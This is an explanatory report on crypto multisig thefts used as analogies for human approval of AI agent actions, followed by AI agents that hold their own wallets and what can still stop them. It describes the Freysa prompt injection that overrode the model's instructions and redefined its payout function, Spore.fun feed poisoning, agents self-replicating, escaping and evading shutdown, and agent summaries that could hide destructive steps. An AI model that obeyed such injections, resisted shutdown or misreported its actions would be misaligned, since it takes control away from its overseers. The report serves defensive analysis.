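Bittensor's key-holders sign with a tool that checks each upgrade against the blockchain. The signers at the crypto exchange Bybit relied on a website to show them what they were signing. In February 2025, hackers altered that website and took about $1.5 billion using three valid signatures, without stealing a key.

### How the website swapped the transaction

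Bybit kept a large amount of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a cold wallet, whose keys stay on offline devices. On 21 February 2025 it was moving some of it to a hot wallet, which is connected to the internet. Bybit (2025) described the transfer as scheduled and routine in a statement that day. The cold wallet was a multisig that ran on Safe's software and needed three signatures. Chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives had to approve the transfer, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025).

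The hackers infected a Safe developer's laptop and used its active login tokens to get past multi-factor authentication, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe's internal investigation reveals developer's laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. This let them change the files that Safe's website sent to its users. Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft, found the same malicious code on every computer that Bybit's signers had used, and no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) summarizes these interim findings. The code acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address, which probably belonged to the hackers, so the website worked normally for everyone else.

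Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out from the altered code what happened each time someone signed:

1. The code saved a copy of the real transfer.
2. It replaced the transfer's contents with the hackers' instructions and sent those to the signer's hardware wallet, the device that holds the key.
3. When the signer approved, it put the original details back next to the new signature and sent both to Safe's server.
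4. The next signer opened what looked like the original transfer.

The server accepted signatures that did not match the transaction stored with them. Safe has since added a check that rejects such mismatches, which would have caught this version of the attack at the first signature. But hackers who controlled the website could also have changed what the page displayed.

Zhou later said that the web address was genuine and the details on the page were correct. He signed last and didn't check the transaction on the screen of his Ledger hardware wallet, according to the security firm CertiK. Checking it might not have helped. When Rivas and colleagues recreated the real and false requests side by side, both consisted mostly of long strings of characters that few people could read. The most important difference was a field called "operation", which had changed from 0 to 1. Even a signer who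 noticed the 1 might have accepted it, because Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of that kind in January.

Some hardware wallets can't display such a request, so their owners have to sign it without seeing its contents. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) traces this problem to the design of wallet signatures, which are easy for computers to verify but hard for people to interpret.

### What the signatures authorized

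In a Safe wallet, the contract that holds the money contains almost no rules of its own. It keeps the address of a second contract in its first storage slot and runs that contract's code, which counts the signatures and allows or blocks the payment.

The operation field determines how the wallet calls another contract. If the field is 0, the wallet makes an ordinary call, and the other contract can change only its own stored data. If it is 1, the wallet makes a delegatecall, which runs the other contract's code on the wallet's stored data.

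The hackers had put two contracts on the blockchain three days earlier. One had a function called "transfer" that took an address and an amount, like the function for an ordinary token payment, but it only wrote that address into the first slot of the wallet's storage. When the wallet received three valid signatures, it ran this function and replaced the address of the contract that held its rules with the address of the hackers' second contract. The second contract had functions for emptying the wallet and didn't require three signatures.

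Bybit's executives had unknowingly rewritten their own multisig's rules. The second and third signatures added almost no protection because all three signers depended on the same website. Shared causes of failure like this make k-of-n arithmetic misleading.

The hackers took about 401,000 ether and several related tokens. CertiK valued the loss at $1.46 billion, and the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) put it at about $1.5 billion. The theft was the largest in crypto until October 2026, when hackers stole $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist*.

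Two minutes after the false transaction went through, the hackers put clean files back on Safe's website. Zhou learned of the theft about half an hour after he had signed. By then Bybit could not stop it, although some researchers estimated within days that the exchange had recovered more than $100 million. Bybit stayed in business by borrowing from other firms and drawing on its reserves. Leaked model weights or a deleted medical record would be harder to recover from than stolen ether, which a company can replace with other ether.

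The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said that outside investigators had found no vulnerability in Safe's smart contracts or in the source code of its website. But the signers were using the copy on Safe's server, which no longer matched that source code, so an audit of the published code could not have protected them. Bybit also had some warning that its setup was weak. According to CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*, it had kept using Safe despite knowing that the software was incompatible with another of its security services.

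### Drift and the approvals that did not expire

On 1 April 2026, hackers took about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, using approvals they had collected in advance from its security council. Any two of the council's five members could hand over control of the exchange. No timelock applied, so the handover took effect immediately, according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026).

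The hackers had spent about six months preparing. People posing as a trading firm met Drift's staff at conferences in several countries and deposited $1 million of their own money on the exchange, according to The Record's *'It reads like a spy novel'* (2026). They also shared software with the staff, and Drift suspects that a code repository or a test version of an app may have infected employees' devices.

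An approval on Solana normally expires soon after signing if nobody submits the transaction. A feature called a durable nonce removes this limit by tying the transaction to a number in a special account. The signature then stays valid until someone advances that number. This helps people who sign offline, but it also lets a thief store an approval and choose when to use it. The signer can't withdraw the approval unless whoever controls the nonce account advances the number.

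BlockSec reconstructed the final days from blockchain records. By 23 March, the hackers appeared to have approvals from two council members. Drift changed the council's membership on 27 March, which invalidated those approvals, but by 30 March the hackers seemed to have two new ones. On 1 April, about a minute after Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal, the hackers submitted two stored transactions that together proposed, approved and carried out a transfer of administrative control.

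They used their administrator powers to make the exchange accept their own nearly worthless token as collateral for loans. They set the token's price, raised the withdrawal limits, and borrowed real assets against the token in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

It is still unclear what the two council members saw when they signed. BlockSec blames phishing or misleading requests, but it wrote its analysis before Drift published its full account. If the members' devices were infected, their screens could have shown a harmless transaction, as they did at Bybit. According to The Hacker News (2026), Drift said its contracts had no flaw and it had no evidence of stolen seed phrases, the lists of words that can restore a wallet's keys.

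Drift's signers lost control of the timing as well as the content of their approval. A request that looks reasonable during a change of council members can be disastrous two days later. The 2-of-5 threshold also helped the hackers, who had to deceive only two people, and the other three had no chance to object.

### Ronin and Parity

The March 2022 theft from Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity, did not require deceiving a signer. Withdrawals from Ronin's bridge to Ethereum needed signatures from five of nine validators. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four. Axie DAO, a community organization, ran a fifth, and in November 2021 it allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf to help with a heavy load of transactions. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody revoked the permission.

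Hackers who broke into Sky Mavis's systems could therefore produce all five required signatures without approval from the other four validators. The bridge was supposed to require agreement among several independent parties, but a single company's security protected all the money. The loss was about $540 million at the time of the theft according to Oman Observer, and $625 million according to Elem and Talmon. The theft came to light only after a user couldn't withdraw money.

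Ronin's weakness had started as a convenience. A list of its nine validators would not have revealed the problem, because it would have shown who owned the keys but not who else could use them. The same problem can arise when a company gives an assistant, a contractor or an AI agent standing permission to approve requests on behalf of another approver, whom the records still show as an independent check.

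Parity's wallets failed in the opposite way in November 2017, when the rightful owners lost control and nobody else gained it. Parity Technologies had built many multisig wallets that relied on one library, a contract containing their shared code. The library had no owner, so a user was able to make himself its owner. He then triggered its self-destruct function, apparently by accident. Parity counted 587 affected wallets holding about 513,774 ether, worth roughly $150 million at the time. Every owner still had a working key, but the wallets no longer had the code to check signatures or send money.

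Bybit's wallet and Parity's wallets were all small contracts that relied on code stored elsewhere. Bybit's wallet could change the address of that code, which let the hackers take it over. Parity's wallets had the address permanently fixed, which prevented that kind of takeover but also meant that their owners couldn't switch to a repaired version of the code. Only a change to Ethereum itself could then have helped Parity's users, and the Ethereum community did not adopt one.

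The principals of an AI system can lose control in the same way if they all hold valid keys but depend on one service to carry out their orders. If that service disappears while the model keeps running elsewhere, a unanimous vote to stop the model has no effect. The AI agent may continue to act with nobody able to command it, whereas Parity's failure at least left the money where it was.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

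People who supervise AI agents also have to approve long technical instructions from short descriptions. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, writes and runs programs on a user's computer. By default, it asks for permission before editing files or running most commands. The user can read the command but often relies on the agent's own brief explanation.

The Bybit attackers had to break into the software between the signers and the transaction, but an AI agent often describes its own actions to the people approving them. The description can mislead even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. For example, its summary of a 200-line script might leave out the one line that deletes a backup, and the user would then approve the deletion without knowing about it.

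AI actions are also harder to display accurately than blockchain transactions. A transaction's code is public, and anyone can predict the result by running it on a copy of the ledger. But a command that downloads and runs a program from the internet may do something different tomorrow, and an email may have effects that nobody can list in advance, even if signers can read all of it before it is sent.

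Requests that change the approval rules are the riskiest. Bybit's signers thought they were moving money, but they were replacing the code that counted their signatures. Some coding agents keep their permissions in a settings file, so a user who approves a harmless-looking edit to that file could remove the need for later approvals. Permission to run a certain kind of command for the rest of a session resembles Drift's stored signatures, because the user gives it in one situation and the agent uses it in another.

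Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

These numbers are consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they see so many, but they don't prove it. Most requests from a good coding agent are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of them harmful. A careful reviewer might refuse those two and 68 others that are merely unhelpful. Someone who refuses 70 at random has the same 93% approval rate but only about a 1-in-200 chance of stopping both harmful actions. To tell these reviewers apart, researchers would have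 to insert requests they know are bad and count how many each reviewer catches.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That's plausible, although people who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may have trusted it more from the start. Whether this kind of supervision is safe depends on the task. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, so it makes sense to let the agent work and correct it afterwards. The Bybit transaction did its damage in a single step, so interrupting a minute later would have been useless.

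Hackers can also use an AI tool to reach the systems that approve transactions. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that hackers infected a Binance employee's computer through a fake job interview, then used an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices, and from there reached the systems that sign transactions. Software with the authority to sign can approve a theft without any person seeing it, and Binance has not reported that anyone deceived a human signer.

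### Which remedies would have worked

Some common safeguards would have helped in some of these cases and done nothing in others.

| Safeguard | Bybit | Drift | Ronin | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent display | Yes, if readable and read | Possibly | No | No |
| Simulation before signing | Yes, if run on the real data | Possibly | No | No |
| Delay before execution | Yes, if someone checked and could cancel | Yes, on the same conditions | Only with faster detection | Possibly, by letting owners withdraw first |
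| Spending limit | Only if the signers couldn't remove it | Only if administrators couldn't raise it | Yes, on the same condition | No |

*Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) argues that signers whose computers have been hacked can still detect tampering if a hardware wallet with its own screen shows the details of the transaction. A wallet program on the infected computer doesn't help, because the attacker can alter what it shows too. Zhou had a separate screen but didn't check it, and its contents may have been unreadable anyway. Translating the transaction into plain language might not have been enough either, because the hackers had named their function "transfer", and a simple translation could have described it as a transfer of zero tokens.

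Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) lists three steps for checking a transaction properly: examine its data on the main computer, compare its hash with the one on the hardware wallet, and repeat the check on a second computer. The security firm considers this an impossible burden for ordinary users and recommends a standard for making requests readable. Even if checking each action took only two minutes, someone who approved 100 agent actions a day would spend three hours and 20 minutes on it. Such checks are practical for a treasury that moves money once a week, but not for a programmer working with a coding agent.

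Simulation runs a transaction on a copy of the blockchain to see what it would do. At Bybit, it could have shown that the wallet's code was about to change, but only if the signers had used the data on the hardware wallet. If they had copied the transaction from the website, they would have simulated the harmless transfer. In the 2024 theft from Radiant Capital, which used a similar false display, the signers' simulations failed to reveal the fraud, according to CertiK. For an AI agent, a trial run in an isolated copy of the system can catch a destructive command, but it can't show how a customer will respond to an email.

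*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes moving the check from the screen to the signing machines. Several independent signers would each decode the exact data, compare its effects with what the user intended, and enforce a budget. A request to replace the wallet's code would go through a separate procedure instead of passing as a payment. The approach is promising for payments because a computer can compare amounts and recipients. It would be much harder to apply to an agent with a vague task such as tidying a database, since the user hasn't specified which effects are acceptable.

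Delays would have helped most at Drift. If the transfer of administrative control had taken a day to take effect, the other council members could have noticed it and, if they had the power, cancelled it. Ronin's operators took six days to notice the theft there, so a two-day delay alone would probably have expired before anyone looked. Delaying everything would also make routine work too slow. A reasonable compromise is to delay changes to the rules and let small payments through immediately.

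A delay or an emergency halt must also cover existing approvals. When Binance halted withdrawals, the hackers could still move funds through a feature of Ethereum, according to Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026). For the same reason, approvals for AI agents should expire quickly, and a stop command should cancel any that the agent hasn't used.

Spending limits don't depend on anyone reading carefully, which makes them especially useful when requests are frequent. But they work only if the same approval that authorizes spending can't also remove them. Drift had withdrawal limits, and the hackers raised them after taking control. A limit in the code of Bybit's wallet would have disappeared when the hackers replaced that code.

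Limits can also create a new way around the multisig. CoinGape's *Gnosis Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M in Suspected Hack* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a thief took $6.45 million from another Safe wallet through an add-on that let selected keys make certain payments with a single signature. An analyst suspected that someone had compromised the add-on or set its permissions too broadly. An owner might use the same kind of add-on to let an AI agent make small payments without constant approval. The agent's allowance then needs a hard cap that only the full group of signers can raise, and the owner should assume that a thief could spend the whole allowance.

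## AI agents that hold their own keys: Truth Terminal, Freysa and Olas

An owner who gives an agent an allowance still controls the account behind it. Some developers instead let the agent sign all transactions, and a few try to ensure that no person can sign at all. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as leading to AI systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement, which they consider possible in the near term.

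### Who can sign

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only drafts transactions and a person signs each one. The person can refuse any transaction but has to read them all.

The next step is to let the agent sign small payments while people co-sign larger ones. This requires an account that can enforce that rule. Xia and colleagues explain that a single private key controls an ordinary Ethereum account, which can't apply rules of its own, so an agent with that key can spend everything. A smart contract account can check each transaction first. Its owner can give the agent a session key, which works only within set limits and expires.

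An agent can also be one signer among several. If it holds one key to a 2-of-3 multisig and people hold the others, the two people can overrule or remove it. If agents hold two of the three keys, they can pay anyone they like, and in a wallet like Safe they can remove the human signer.

In the most extreme arrangement, the only key is inside a trusted execution environment. This is sealed hardware that prevents even the machine's owner from altering the program it runs or reading the program's secrets.

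| Arrangement | What agents can do without people | What people can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| A person signs everything | Draft transactions | Refuse to sign |
| The agent signs within limits | Spend the allowance | Cancel the allowance and move the rest |
| The agent holds one of three keys, and two must sign | Nothing | Overrule or remove the agent, if both people agree |
| Only the sealed hardware holds the key | Anything its code permits | Use a control built into the code, or cut off what the agent runs on |

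### Truth Terminal: a person behind the wallet

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, created in 2024. It posted jokes and manifestos on X, and the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Its posts then inspired other people to launch a token called GOAT. Wallets linked to the bot and its creator were worth up to $66 million, according to *AI bot becomes crypto millionaire and demands to be recognized as human*.

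*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes Truth Terminal as independently managing its own X account and wallet. But Ayrey said that he managed the wallet himself, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He said he would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity, and would leave its holdings alone until a transparent governance process was in place.

Ayrey also had the log-ins for the X account, according to the Daily Dot. He said he didn't post with them, but he had deleted two posts and was monitoring the bot in real time. For other decisions, Ayrey asks the bot what it wants and then works to carry it out, according to *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (bbctodays.pages.dev, 2025). Truth Terminal therefore belongs in the first row of the table, no matter how independent its posts sound.

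*Truth Terminal*, a report on all-global-news.pages.dev, partly contradicts this. It says Ayrey couldn't withdraw Andreessen's grant without the approval of a "Truth Terminal council". Both versions could be true if the grant was in a separate wallet, but the report names no council members, and Ayrey's own statement is better evidence of who controlled the tokens.

Truth Terminal's founder later sold some of the bot's tokens. Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, reports a private sale of its holdings in another joke token, on the condition that the buyer hold them responsibly. CryptoRank, which valued the whole portfolio at $43 million, described the handover to a legal entity as still to come. People who had sent tokens to the AI, perhaps expecting it never to sell them, were depending on one man's judgment.

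The legal entity is a non-profit foundation called Truth Collective, created in early 2025. According to dev.ua, it is meant to manage the bot's crypto and intellectual property until AI systems can own property and pay taxes. Hu and colleagues report that Ayrey had earlier considered a charitable trust whose trustees would guide the bot's development. Either body could replace one person's control with a group's, but only if its members also get the keys and log-ins. A foundation that legally owns the tokens can't stop someone who can still sign alone from selling them.

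### Freysa: persuading the signer

In November 2024, the developers of an AI agent called Freysa made a game of the main weakness of self-signing agents. They put a language model in charge of a pot of ether and instructed it never to release the money. Anyone could pay to send it a message and try to get it to pay out. The fee started at about $10 and rose with each attempt, up to a maximum of $4,500, and most of it went into the pot. The first 481 attempts failed, and the sender of the 482nd won about $47,000.

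The winner got the pot by sending the model a message, without stealing a key or breaking into a server. In the message, the winner told the model that it had entered a new session in which its earlier instructions no longer applied. The winner then redefined "approveTransfer", the function that paid out the money, as the one to use when money came in, and offered to contribute $100 to the pot. The model called approveTransfer to accept the contribution, and the pot went to the winner.

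In one later round, players had to get Freysa to say "I love you" rather than hand over money, and somebody managed that too.

Freysa resisted more than 99% of the messages in the first contest, a rate that would be excellent for a customer service bot but is poor for an agent that controls a treasury. An agent that resists each attempt with a probability of 99.8% has about an 86% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Real attackers would do better because they can learn from earlier failures, and they usually don't have to pay thousands of dollars per message.

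Freysa's developers have since presented it as a sovereign agent whose keys stay inside a trusted execution environment. If so, they can't simply take its money. But the winning message would have worked just as well with the key stored this way, because the hardware protects the key from people but doesn't improve the judgment of the model that uses it. The claim also doesn't establish who can change Freysa's code. To determine that, an outsider would need the source code, proof that the hardware is running it, and the rules for replacing it.

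### Olas: several copies of one program

Olas spreads control of an agent's wallet over several machines. *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, names it among the frameworks for autonomous economic agents, which make their own financial decisions and carry out the transactions. An Olas service works roughly like this:

1. A developer registers the program on the blockchain and specifies how many copies should run.
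2. Operators put down deposits, and each registers an address for the copy on their machine.
3. Olas creates a Safe multisig whose signers are those addresses.
4. The copies exchange messages until they agree on the next action. Once enough of them have signed, the wallet carries it out.

The signing threshold for n copies is at least (2n + 1)/3, rounded up, so at least three of four copies must sign, or five of seven. Many Olas agents run as a single copy, so their multisig has only one signer.

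With four copies, the threshold protects against a faulty machine or a dishonest operator. If each operator has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, there is about a 0.05% chance that at least three of the four are dishonest. But the threshold does little against a mistake in the code, because all four copies run the same code. If a forged web page has a 2% chance of making the program pay a thief, and all four copies read the page and react the same way, the chance of a theft is still 2%.

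Language models' answers vary from run to run even with identical inputs, as Algithami notes, so a deceptive page might not fool all four copies. But the copies need to agree on one transaction before they can sign it. If one copy asks the model what to do and the others only check that the transaction matches the model's answer, all four signatures depend on that one answer.

Using a different model for each copy would help, but only to a limited extent. Allen and colleagues point out that AI models tend to fail in similar ways, and that prompts written to defeat one model's safeguards often work on others. Three people can also make the same mistake, as Bybit's executives did, but a person can call a colleague to ask why the exchange is sending money to an unfamiliar recipient. A copy of a program questions a transfer only if someone wrote that check into its code.

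People still have some control over Olas through its operators. When three of four copies must sign and each copy has a different operator, any two operators can freeze the wallet by switching off their machines. If one company runs all four copies, however, it can stop the service or empty the wallet alone, so how many people control the wallet depends on the number of operators, not the number of signatures.

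### How to keep a key from its developer

Operators or developers can misuse a key only if they can read it. A trusted execution environment prevents this by sealing off part of a computer's memory from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. A developer can use one to give an agent a wallet as follows:

1. The developer publishes the agent's code, from which anyone can compute a hash.
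2. The hardware loads the code into the sealed memory.
3. The code generates a private key there and releases only the matching public address.
4. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that code with this hash is running and controls this address.
5. Users compare the hash with the published code before sending money.

The same method can protect social media accounts. A developer told Hu and colleagues in an interview that his team could not access its agent's email or Twitter account, although the agent could still post. ElizaOS, a popular open-source framework for building agents, has a partnership with the Oasis blockchain that lets developers run agents in sealed hardware, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025).

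Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Allen and colleagues note that the manufacturer could have kept a copy of the chip's private key, and that attackers may find flaws in the chip. An attestation proves only which code is running. If the code is secret, users know that the chip is running it faithfully but not whether it is safe. Even if the code is public, users can't tell from a language model's hash how it will respond to a clever message from a stranger.

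### What can still stop a sealed agent

Sealing the key removes one human control, but the agent still depends on other people's services.

If an agent runs in one place, the hosting company can stop it by switching off the machine. But if the key exists only on that machine, a power failure could permanently destroy access to the money, so a careful developer will arrange for other sealed machines to recover the key. No single company can then stop the agent. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down irreversibly and won't start again elsewhere.

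The model provider can close the agent's account, which immediately halts an agent that uses a commercial model such as Claude. An agent that uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can move to another provider. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper about agents that outlive their owners, points out that such an agent can already buy what it needs. For example, Venice.ai sells access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account.

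An agent would also stop if it ran out of money, though perhaps not soon. An agent that costs $100 a day and has $1 million can run for 27 years, and anyone can send it more. Blocking its money may be easier. Many agents pay in stablecoins, tokens that track the dollar, and Allen and colleagues note that the two main issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze them and do so when sanctions require it. They cannot freeze the funds of an agent that holds only ether.

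An upgrade key, if the developer kept one, gives the most complete control over an agent. Whoever controls the key can approve code that shuts the agent down or hands over its wallet. One developer in the interview study said his company lets customers put updates under a single key, a multisig or a DAO vote. Even if nobody can access an agent's wallet directly, two people who can replace its program still control it, much as the Triumvirate controls Bittensor. Having no upgrade key prevents this kind of abuse but also makes bugs impossible to fix.

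### What the builders think

To find out why anyone would want such agents, Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience deploying them, mostly developers and founders, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also transcribed ten public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit. One researcher coded the transcripts by theme, and the others reviewed the coding.

The builders' main motive was distrust of people. One said traders trust these agents more than a human key holder, who might dump the tokens. Another said AI systems wouldn't trick people the way humans do. There was no agreed definition of a decentralized agent, and most agents weren't fully decentralized. A manager at a crypto finance company observed that the models don't run on a blockchain and that much of what agents do happens on centralized platforms.

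Hu and colleagues identify a central dilemma. Developers seal an agent so that users needn't trust any human, but users then have to trust a language model, which can hallucinate or be tricked. A kill switch would help if the model misbehaved, but users would then have to trust whoever controlled it, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary. Their comparison of centralized and decentralized agents lists the kill switch for decentralized agents as "No by Default".

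In Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents create new agents and issue their own tokens, attackers flooded one agent's Twitter feed with messages about a token until the agent treated the token as its own. The developers had added a kill switch, but it stopped an agent only if its token's market value fell for two weeks. The switch would therefore remove unpopular agents but not one that was making money by deceiving people.

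Several interviewees said that people could stop most current agents by cutting off their data feeds or outside services. Others wanted human "counselors" who could veto risky actions, or a group of signers who could freeze an agent. Their accounts are useful because they know the systems, but the sample is small and consists largely of people who build or invest in them. Hu and colleagues did not seek out people whom an agent had harmed. The participants' belief that machines are more honest than people helps show why they build these agents, but it isn't evidence of how the agents behave.

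### Unstoppable agents and rogue contracts

In a survey edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape from its restricted environment and copy itself. Such an agent could do harm without having a malicious goal. Training often rewards something slightly different from what the developers wanted, and an agent with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

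The survey cites experiments in which AI models made working copies of themselves on the same computer. Spreading to outside machines was harder. In tests by Black and colleagues, models could rent servers and write self-spreading programs but couldn't complete the whole process. Identity checks on customers were a particular obstacle. Models have improved quickly since then, and services that accept cryptocurrency without an account don't ask for identification. Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone could reliably find and shut down such an agent on a network where no single party has the authority to intervene.

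They also describe a danger that needs no agent at all. A rogue smart contract offers a reward for a crime and uses an AI model to decide whether someone has earned it. Their example is a bounty for vandalizing the Washington Monument:

1. The criminal chooses a distinctive detail, such as a red balloon, and sends the contract a cryptographic commitment, which hides the detail but prevents any later change.
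2. The criminal flies a giant red balloon from the monument, and the newspapers report it.
3. The criminal reveals the detail to the contract.
4. The contract asks a language model whether news reports of the vandalism mention a red balloon.
5. If the answer is yes, the contract pays.

Only someone involved would have known about the balloon in advance, so the contract can pay the right person without identifying them, and neither side has to trust the other. Before language models, a contract had no good way to check whether a news story matched.

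Once the contract is on the blockchain, it may be impossible to cancel. The weak point is step 4, because the contract relies on an outside service, called an oracle, to consult the model. The model can refuse to answer, but a question about a balloon in a news story sounds harmless. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest also showing the model the contract's code, which reveals what the answer will trigger. They concede that the model would sometimes refuse legitimate requests or miss criminal ones, and that criminals might set up an oracle with no safeguards. Police could still trace the payment, unless the parties used tools that hide it.

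### Whether people should keep a key

The case for removing human keys rests on real failures. Ayrey could sell tokens that strangers had given to his bot. An owner can also be robbed of the key, be bribed to misuse it, or use it to silence an agent that publishes something embarrassing. None of this can happen with a key that no person holds. The agent also keeps working when its founders lose interest, and one builder in the interview study liked that nobody has to wake up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction.

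But Freysa gave away its money even though no owner was dishonest, and the Spore.fun agent treated a false claim as true because strangers repeated it. A person with a key could have limited the damage in either case. Removing that person also makes it harder to decide who should pay for the harm, since the developer may no longer control the agent and the agent can't be sued.

Much of the case for removal is that owners can take the money, but a developer can prevent that without giving up the ability to stop the agent. The sealed code could include an expiring pause like the one suggested for Bittensor, which would let a few outside signers freeze the wallet for a week but never spend from it. The signers could still censor the agent for a week at a time, so some people may reasonably prefer to do without them for an agent that tells jokes. An agent that manages other people's savings should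 have them, because its depositors have more to fear from an error that nobody can stop than from an unjustified week's delay.

Freezing the wallet doesn't stop the program, so the signers would also need a way to suspend the agent itself. The sealed hardware would have to enforce the suspension on every copy of the agent that can use the key.

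## Compound and Beanstalk: winning a token vote by buying or borrowing

A developer can let the token holders of a DAO, rather than a few signers, decide whether to freeze or update an agent. An attacker can then buy voting tokens openly on exchanges or borrow them from other services, instead of stealing a key or deceiving a signer. How much protection the vote provides depends mostly on how many tokens other people vote with.

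### How few people decide

In 39 of 48 active Ethereum DAOs with large treasuries, the top ten wallets held more than half of the voting power, enough to decide a vote. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) report this in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, using blockchain data from 1 September 2025. One person can own several wallets, so fewer than ten people may hold that power.

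In 36 of the 48 DAOs, tokens carry no votes until their holder registers a wallet. Holders had registered only 21% of the outstanding tokens on average, which limits turnout. Many of the other tokens are on exchanges or in lending services, which hold them for customers and usually don't vote. In 14 DAOs, these services held more tokens than all the registered voters combined.

Actual turnout is lower. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) examined 26 DAOs in March 2024 and found that holders voted with an average of 5% of all tokens. Many DAOs require holders to delegate their tokens, to themselves or to someone else, before a vote. In those DAOs, turnout was 34% of the delegated tokens. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) counted members rather than tokens and found that, in the median DAO, only 4.16% of members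 had cast an on-chain vote or submitted a proposal.

One vote can attract more people than another but fewer tokens. Uniswap, a crypto exchange, holds a free off-chain poll before each binding vote, in which voters pay a transaction fee. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) found that more people vote in the polls but that the binding votes attract far more tokens, probably because large holders don't bother with a poll that has no direct effect.

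Turnout is much higher in DAOs on the Internet Computer blockchain, where voters with about 64% of the voting power take part on average, according to *Democracy for DAOs* (2025). But voting power there comes only from tokens locked in deposits called "neurons", so the percentage leaves out everyone who hasn't locked any.

Studies since 2022 have found token voting power concentrated among a few voters. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) studied Compound, Uniswap and ENS, and Pahari and colleagues cite its finding that three wallets typically cast more than half of the votes. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) found that in January 2023, fewer than ten delegates held a majority in all but four of the DAOs it studied. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found that in 48 Uniswap votes, the largest voter cast 46% of the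 votes on average, although concentration gradually declined over the period.

Part of the explanation is that voting takes money and attention. Casting a vote at Compound cost an average of $7.88 in fees, according to *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024). That is a lot for someone with a few hundred dollars in tokens and trivial for a fund. Tchuente (2026) tracked DAOs from quarter to quarter and found that beyond a certain level of activity, additional proposals brought in fewer additional voters. A DAO that asked its members to approve many of an AI agent's decisions would probably run into the same limit.

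### The price of a majority

Suppose a DAO has 10 million tokens worth $50 each. If every holder voted, an attacker would need just over half the supply, costing about $250 million. But if holders usually vote with only 5% of the tokens, and all of them oppose the attacker, the attacker can win by buying 500,001 tokens from nonvoters for about $25 million. Buying from the usual voters instead would take about half as many tokens, since each purchase adds a vote in favor and removes one against.

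A quorum of 4%, or 400,000 votes, doesn't help, because the attacker can reach it alone. A quorum of 10% doubles the price of the attack to $50 million if only votes in favor count toward it. But then the habitual voters can't pass anything on their own, including an order to stop an AI agent. If votes against also count, the attacker's opponents help reach the quorum by voting, so they would do better not to vote.

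Buying so many tokens also drives up the price. If it rises steadily from $50 to $75 during the purchase, the attacker pays an average of $62.50, or about $31 million in total. The tokens may not all be for sale in one place. Feichtinger and colleagues found enough tokens on Uniswap to outvote the usual voters in only two of the 26 DAOs. They didn't count centralized exchanges, where an attacker could buy many more.

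The attacker still owns the tokens after the vote and can resell them, so the cost of the attack is the loss on resale. If the price has fallen to $40 by then, the loss is $22.50 a token, or about $11 million, and the attack is profitable if it brings in more than that.

Borrowing tokens avoids most of the price risk of buying them. At 10% annual interest, borrowing $25 million worth of tokens for ten days costs about $68,000. The borrower has to put up collateral, usually worth more than the loan, and the lender must have enough tokens. In early 2022 the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun allegedly borrowed a large amount of MakerDAO's token to sway a vote, then returned it without voting after others noticed.

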